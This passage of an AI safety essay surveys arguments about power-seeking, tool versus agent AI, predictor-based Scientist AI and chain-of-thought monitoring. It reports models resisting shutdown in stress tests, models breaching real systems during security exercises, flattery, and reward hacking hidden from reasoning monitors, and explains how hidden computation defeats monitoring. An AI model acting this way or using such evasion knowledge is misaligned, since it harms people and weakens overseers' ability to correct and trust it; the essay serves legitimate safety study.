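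Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacked an earlier step, arguing that none of the theorems people cite states that an agent must maximize expected utility or else follow a strategy that is worse by the agent's own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they rest on assumptions about how the agent behaves and so aren't theorems.

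Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still can't choose, their preferences have a gap, and no single utility scale can represent them.

This person could also lose money to a money pump, but they can avoid it by following one rule: never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Without this rule, they might swap the egg for the album, since they don't prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since they don't prefer the album to that either. They would then have lost a dollar for nothing. The rule makes them refuse the second swap and keep the album, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg they gave up. Thornley shows that this rule never forces them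 to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades on offer.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and argued that rejecting these arguments would take a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of deriving exploitation. Another possible reply is that, after the first swap, someone who follows the rule acts as if they preferred the album to the cheaper egg, so an observer who saw only that one sequence of trades could describe it with an ordinary utility function. By Shah's argument, though, any sequence of trades can be described this way.

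The dispute matters for safety because completeness rules out a kind of agent that developers might want. An agent with a preferential gap between staying on and being switched off would not have to give up even a little of what it values to stay on. Thornley's rule shows that such an agent could be hard to exploit, but not that training would produce one. Training that compares every result on a single numerical scale may push towards complete preferences.

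### What tests on language models can establish

Neither route shows whether current AI systems try to keep power, so researchers have to test them. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment, which TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes. The researchers gave leading models control of an email account in simulated companies and found that, under enough pressure, the models chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or to keep themselves running.

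These results refute the claim that language models can't behave this way, but they are weaker evidence for the power-seeking theorem. The researchers designed the situations as stress tests, so the results don't show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. The models might have reasoned that they needed to keep running to finish their task, as Omohundro predicted, or they might have been continuing a familiar story. Their training text includes a lot of fiction in which an AI resists shutdown, and a system trained to continue text could reproduce that plot without planning to gain power.

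To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give a model many different goals and vary whether staying on would help it achieve them. In some trials the model would have to keep running to finish its work, and in others shutting it down would let a better system finish the work sooner. If the model resists shutdown only when staying on serves its goal, it is probably reasoning about means and ends. If it resists just as often when shutdown would help, imitation or a trained aversion to shutdown is the better explanation. Repeating the trials in settings that look nothing like a story about a rebellious AI would help to distinguish imitation from a trained aversion.

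## The claim that a predictor or a tool has no goals

The arguments about power-seeking apply only to systems that pursue goals. Several people have therefore proposed building AI without goals and argued that its structure would make it safe.

### A map that only shows the route

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He complained that the institute took for granted that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can ignore the route, and the program has no reason to trick anyone.

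Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action *A* would maximize some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out *A*, while the tool shows people what *A* is and what it would probably lead to. He argued that wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose the tool's version of the second. He thought this should be "our default picture" of how artificial general intelligence would work.

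The safety in this proposal depends on how the system is deployed, since the result of the same calculation could be displayed on a screen or used to control a robot arm. Connecting it to the robot arm removes the safety. Karnofsky saw this and said the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He also thought a tool could recommend collecting more data without collecting it, and that self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and yield another tool.

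Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute that the display step is much harder than it sounds. If someone asks a chess program why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a search tree with billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer drug, nobody can confirm by reading it that the resulting protein will work. A powerful tool therefore has to choose what to tell people, and its designers have to define what makes one report better than another. Suppose they score reports by their results, so that the tool picks

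report = arg max*ᵣ* *E*[*P* | people read *r*]

The tool may then report something false because people who believe it will act in a way that raises *P*, which makes the report an action. Scoring reports by how well readers can foresee the outcome has a different fault. A bleak forecast may come true because the patient who read it gave up.

Yudkowsky also disputed that most software works like Google Maps. A car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders without asking anyone, because asking would be more trouble than it was worth.

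### Why people replace tools with agents

That last point became the main theme of Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from 2016. Suppose that human review takes up a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, and that AI makes everything else *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If human review takes a fraction *h* of the time a task needs, a faster AI can never speed up the whole task by more than a factor of 1/*h*. When review takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed, so the better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the reviewer. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of people and programs. At first the people chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

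Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to look something up. An agent can match a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it learns when not to act. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is. GPT-3 learned a great deal from a fixed collection of text it did not choose.

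*Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI itself is an unusually capable resource for its owner. If the owner asks it for the best plan, the correct answer may be a plan that the AI carries out itself.

### A simulator and its characters

With language models, people could make the different argument that the network itself had no goals, whatever its users connected it to. In 2022 a writer known as Janus argued that a model trained to predict text is a simulator. On this view, it can portray a scheming villain or a helpful librarian without sharing the character's goals, roughly as the laws of physics govern a student who wants to pass a test but have no such goal themselves.

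Janus supported this by pointing out that in pretraining the network predicts text that people have already written, and the learning algorithm never tests the consequences of the network's output. An agent that valued accurate prediction would want to make the world more predictable and would resist being switched off, but pretraining gives the network no incentive to do either.

The linking assumption is that a network won't acquire aims that its training doesn't reward. That is plausible, but an agent that predicted well for some hidden reason would score just as highly in training. Janus's claim also covers only the pretrained network. It rests on the fact that pretraining doesn't reward the network for results, which no longer holds once reinforcement learning does. Even if the network itself has no goals, the characters it produces can still cause harm, for example when one writes a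 command to delete a file and software runs it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines when a pure predictor would be safe to use. It treats a prompt as evidence about the world, from which the model infers what kind of author would have written the text. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an announcement of a full solution.

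The danger is that the likeliest author of a brilliant text may be an AI. Suppose the model gives odds of 1 to 10,000 that a dangerous AI secretly exists and is writing. Suppose also that such an AI would produce the requested text one time in a hundred, and a human one time in a million. Then

*P*(AI) / *P*(human) ≈ (1/10,000) × (1/100) / (1/1,000,000) = 1

The model should now assign equal probability to an AI author and a human one, so half the time it will write what a dangerous AI would write. Asking for even more impressive work makes this more likely. Hubinger and colleagues recommended asking only for work that humans could plausibly have done. They considered it highly unsafe to have a predictor write an AI assistant's lines, which is how people were already using chatbots.

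They were unsure what reinforcement learning does to a predictor. One common method subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the pretrained model's probabilities *p*₀. The best possible result of such training gives each response *x* the probability

π(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) · *e*^(*r*(*x*)/β)

where *r* is the reward. This looks like a predictor that has updated on new evidence. Suppose that a flattering answer starts with a 1 per cent probability and an honest one with 99 per cent, and that flattery earns 2 more points of reward. With β = 1, flattery rises to 7 per cent. With β = 0.25, it rises to 97 per cent.

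The formula describes the output of ideal training but not how the network works internally. Hubinger and colleagues thought that the fine-tuned model might still be a predictor, predicting what a particular helpful author would write. But training might also remove everything except the author's planning, which the model would then use directly to choose what to write. In that case, changing the prompt would no longer make the model safe.

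### What developers built

Developers kept to none of these conditions. They trained predictors to play AI assistants, rewarded them first for winning approval and then for completing tasks, gave them tools, and ran them in loops that fed the result of each action back as input. Reinforcement learning also made at least one model more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted. By 2026, companies were selling these systems as agents, and Anthropic's Claude Code had an "auto mode" for working with less supervision.

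The motives were largely those Gwern had described. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that users want agents and that selling them makes business sense. It adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like, even if its developers don't intend it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs was "irresistible".

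In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three such incidents on 30 July, then later found a fourth. In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of all four. The exercises asked Claude to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's machine. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because someone had misconfigured the test environment. In each run, one copy of the model worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

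| Model | How it treated signs that the target was real | What changed its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence | In reruns, only unambiguous evidence made it stop |
| Internal research model | Investigated, and wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the whole internet | It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on |
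| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise included it | In reruns, signs that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed |

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went on to outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has examined this case only briefly.

In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The company found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. METR is conducting an independent investigation. These findings don't cover a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute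 on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

The four incidents are fairly good evidence against the idea that a system without aims of its own is harmless. As far as Anthropic could tell, the models' only aim was to finish the exercise. People had given them that goal, and the harm came from how they pursued it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. All three have broadly the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from training.

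### Was the tool argument false?

Karnofsky's forecast that tools would become the default was wrong. His conditional claim, that a program with separate steps for scoring and display has no reason to deceive, is harder to judge because nobody has built a very capable general AI of that kind. A language model's code has no point where programmers could separate working out the best action from deciding what to say about it. The claim may be true of Google Maps without applying to the systems people now worry about.

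Early chatbots met part of his condition because they could only display text, but they still learned to flatter. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites this flattery as a present-day case of misalignment that can harm vulnerable users by confirming dangerous beliefs. Developers had rewarded answers for their effect on the people who rated them, which is close to the fault Yudkowsky described in reports scored by their results. Keeping an AI away from the controls is therefore not enough to make it a tool if its training selects words for their effect on readers.

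### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without acting on the world, and calls it safe by design. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, compares it to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the idea and set out the safety argument mathematically in a 2026 paper.

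The first change is to the training data. Most text would be presented as a record that someone made a claim, and the system would separately estimate whether the claim is true. The system would then treat a threat or a lie as behaviour to explain, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue it. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

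The second change, called consequence invariance, is that nothing in training may depend on what happens after the system releases a prediction. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 2 per cent chance of failure, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 2 per cent of the time. If it announces 50 per cent, many withdraw their money and the bank fails half the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average −log *p* penalty is about 0.10 for the first and 0.69 for the second. If it announced 98 per cent and the resulting panic made failure 98 per cent likely, it would score as well as it did with the 2 per cent forecast. A system trained on the scores of its published forecasts would therefore learn to push events towards whichever outcome was easiest to predict. A system trained on a fixed set of past cases can't affect the outcomes, so training doesn't teach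 it to do this.

Any action would come from separate code that people can inspect. That code would also use the predictor as a guardrail, withholding an answer or blocking an agent's action if

log-odds(harm | release) − log-odds(harm | withhold) > α

If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the difference is about 2.3, so any threshold α below that would block the answer. This is also a reply to Gwern, because the predictor doesn't have to out-compete agents if it can supervise them. The Mythos 5 incident gives the idea some support. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A judge that isn't trying to finish the task may well assess the evidence more accurately, though these copies were ordinary Claude models,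 not disinterested predictors.

The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a catastrophe, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose it takes 20 such errors, each with a one in ten chance. The probability of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰ if they are independent, but could be as high as one in ten if they share a cause. Bengio and colleagues argue that few of the networks training could start from make coordinated errors, and that consequence-invariant training does not select for them.

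In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. This is a counting argument, but with a reassuring conclusion instead of the usual alarming one. Like the counts of schemers' goals, it establishes little without a premise about training, in this case that training doesn't favour the dangerous predictors.

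Hubinger and colleagues had given reasons to doubt that premise for predictors in general. A predictor can't model the whole world in detail, so it has to plan how to use its own computation. It might search for a useful program and run a harmful one, or come to treat the outside world as another resource for making predictions. They still thought prediction was the easiest goal to train into a model safely, because it is simple to specify.

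The 2026 paper acknowledges that it lists requirements for converting text into claims and facts but gives no finished algorithm for doing so. It also acknowledges that its safety result is relative to what the data support, so the result offers no protection from a hazard that the data don't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor, although LawZero is now researching such agents. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component that needs safeguards for the whole system around it.

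Critics also doubt that the method will work as well in practice as in theory. They argue that Scientist AI may arrive too late because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. A guardrail might not need to match an agent at everything, but it would have to analyse the agent's plans well enough to predict the harm.

The condition would also be easy to break by accident. Bengio and colleagues rule out letting the results of deployment influence which predictor comes next. A company would break this condition if it tried several versions and kept the one its customers liked best, or the one that blocked the fewest profitable actions, even if it never wrote a reward function.

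## The claim that hard reasoning must appear in readable text

Another safety argument relies on the structure of the language models that companies already use, whereas Scientist AI would require a new kind of training. A transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps in one forward pass, so it has to write down the intermediate results of any longer reasoning, and people can read what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) set out this argument and recommended that developers use software to flag signs of misbehaviour in models' chains of thought. Its authors worked at rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at research institutes.

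"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" distinguishes two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning: it may be unable to do the task otherwise, or it may just tend to think aloud. The next round of training can remove a tendency, but a limit set by the architecture should last as long as the architecture does.

### The premises and their support

Korbak and colleagues claim that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand this text by default. Getting from there to a conclusion about safety takes six premises:

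1. One forward pass does a limited number of steps in a row. (Proved for standard transformers.)
2. Information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through a written token. (True by design in standard transformers.)
3. A computation that needs more steps in a row than one pass allows must therefore use written tokens. (Follows from 1 and 2.)
4. Seriously harmful behaviour needs a computation that long. (Assumed.)
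5. The written tokens state the relevant reasoning in a form people can understand. (An observation about some current models.)
6. Future models will keep the design that makes 1 and 2 true. (Up to developers.)

The theorems about transformers support only the first three. They would also hold for a model whose text meant nothing to a human reader. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this and say their claim doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work, since a model may write out some of its reasoning but omit the part that matters.

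### How many steps fit into one pass

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) expresses the limit on a forward pass as a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a system's computation that doesn't pass through a readable point, counted in simple operations on one or two numbers. A network can do many operations at once, but adding eight numbers still takes three rounds, because each round adds pairs and halves the number remaining. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds. Hand calculations in the paper give upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. The actual depths could be lower, since there may be a shorter way to compute the same function.

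For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of the network's vectors, *S* the number of tokens in the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the length of the vectors adds only 400, so a much larger model of the same design need not be much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

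It is hard to say how much planning fits into 8,600 steps when each step is a single piece of arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems. But like the TC0 bound, their result concerns problems that grow without limit, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular harmful plan is too long for a particular model.

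### Designs that don't need the text

A standard transformer's token is a narrow channel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. Researchers have built several designs that let the network pass more than this back to its early layers:

- COCONUT, a 2024 design from Meta, takes the vector at the end of one forward pass and feeds it straight back in as the next input. A vector of 8,192 numbers, stored in 16 bits each, has room for 131,072 bits.
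- A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token.
- A full-bandwidth transformer, described in 2026, writes tokens as usual but also passes vectors from one step to the next. Its text stays visible but no longer has to carry the reasoning.

The table applies Sheffield and colleagues' method to the 100-layer example.

| Design | Longest stretch without a readable token | Depth |
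|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One forward pass | 8,600 |
| All layers looped four times per token | Four runs through the layers | 34,400 |
| Chain of thought made of 1,000 vectors | 1,000 forward passes | 8,600,000 |
| Unreadable memory kept between sessions | Everything that fed into the memory | No fixed limit |

The theorem remains true, but these designs don't meet one of its conditions. A looped model still has a limit, and if it loops 60 layers twice, that limit may be no higher than an ordinary model's with 120 different layers. When the chain of thought is made of vectors, the limit grows with every step, so the argument no longer gives any reason to expect long reasoning to be readable.

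The result can also depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces a block of text by revising it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if people can't interpret the intermediate states, and at 1.1 times if they can.

Sheffield and colleagues propose treating a model's tokens as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material people understand, its developers haven't added new kinds of output, and they haven't trained it to use the tokens as a code for something else. Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, while the design is still easy to change. But the rule gives the same result even if later training turns the text into gibberish, so it can't be used to check whether anyone can still understand the reasoning.

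### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of a new model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless". Wildeford noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face in July. Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Studies suggest that looping can match a standard model's performance with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, so other companies have a strong reason to copy it and take it further.

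Kahn also writes that a looped model produces no readable text except its final answer. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka disagrees. He says that looping only adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, and that the model can still write a chain of thought. Raschka's account fits the definition of the design better. He adds that a model with more hidden computation may need to write fewer steps, but that making an ordinary model larger would have the same effect.

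OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-authored the 2025 paper with Korbak, replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning readable. According to Sheffield and colleagues, he also said that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They point out that GPT-4 may have been deeper than the models between it and Astra, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

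Whatever the cause, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, though the evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to avoid detection. In other tests, Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the problem may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning, which is where the structural argument would predict it.

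Developers could separate the effects of looping and training by training two models that differ only in the number of loops, then comparing what each can do without writing out its reasoning and how much a reader can learn from its text.

### What a model can do without writing

The amount of reasoning that fits into a forward pass depends on training as well as depth. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports tests in which Astra had to answer without written reasoning. One test required a chain of look-ups, each depending on the result of the last. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten, while an earlier model, GPT-5.5, got 63 per cent right. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, accuracy rose from 1 to 55 per cent. Astra still scored only 31 per cent on sudoku.

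The researchers guess that Astra's 50 per cent time horizon without written reasoning is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This guess is shaky because Astra got at least 98 per cent on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, which is too high for a good estimate. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. Without these, the estimate was 2.5 hours. One commenter saw no basis for the assumption and preferred to say only that the horizon was probably above 8 minutes.

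The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of serial depth, since an hour-long task can consist mostly of steps that a network can do in parallel. In another test, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12 percentage points, from 77 per cent. The numbers contained no reasoning but gave the network more positions to compute with, so a better score with more text doesn't necessarily mean that the model is using the text's content.

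These results matter for the premise that serious harm requires long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues thought this likely for harms that involve planning ahead, such as a model copying itself to another computer, but left the question open. They also warned that fewer tasks would need written reasoning as models learned to do more internally. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers who rely on monitoring must also show that their models can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. The depth bound can't show this, because some harmful actions are simple. For example, an agent with authority over a company's files can delete them with one short command.

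### Whether the text mentions what mattered

Researchers often test a chain of thought by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

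Other tests of R1 gave very different figures. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but reported fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. So there is no single rate at which a model's text reveals its reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found misleading explanations on ordinary test questions with no planted hints.

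None of this contradicts the theorem. Following a hint takes almost no serial reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write it down. These studies therefore measure its tendency to write reasoning down when it doesn't need to. A better test is a task that the model can do only by writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments of this kind, in which models struggled to complete the task without a monitor detecting the target behaviour. That supports the structural argument for the models tested, but the argument covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing.

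### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers can also damage the text by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Use of hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
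| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, from 100 to 126, the hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who searched the text for mentions of hacking would have concluded that the penalty was working well.

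After Google removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, the model in a comparable run kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The depth bound offered no protection because the model could take many of these shortcuts without discussing them.

Google's result may not hold for every such accident. OpenAI also graded chains of thought by mistake and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. But Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake. Later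 models could also inherit the misleading reasoning if developers use the affected text to start training them.

Training can also make models' behaviour easier to predict from their chains of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an objective that did this, including in models whose monitorability had already declined. Nobody yet knows how well the improvement survives further training, or how long it will last as models get better at working without written steps.
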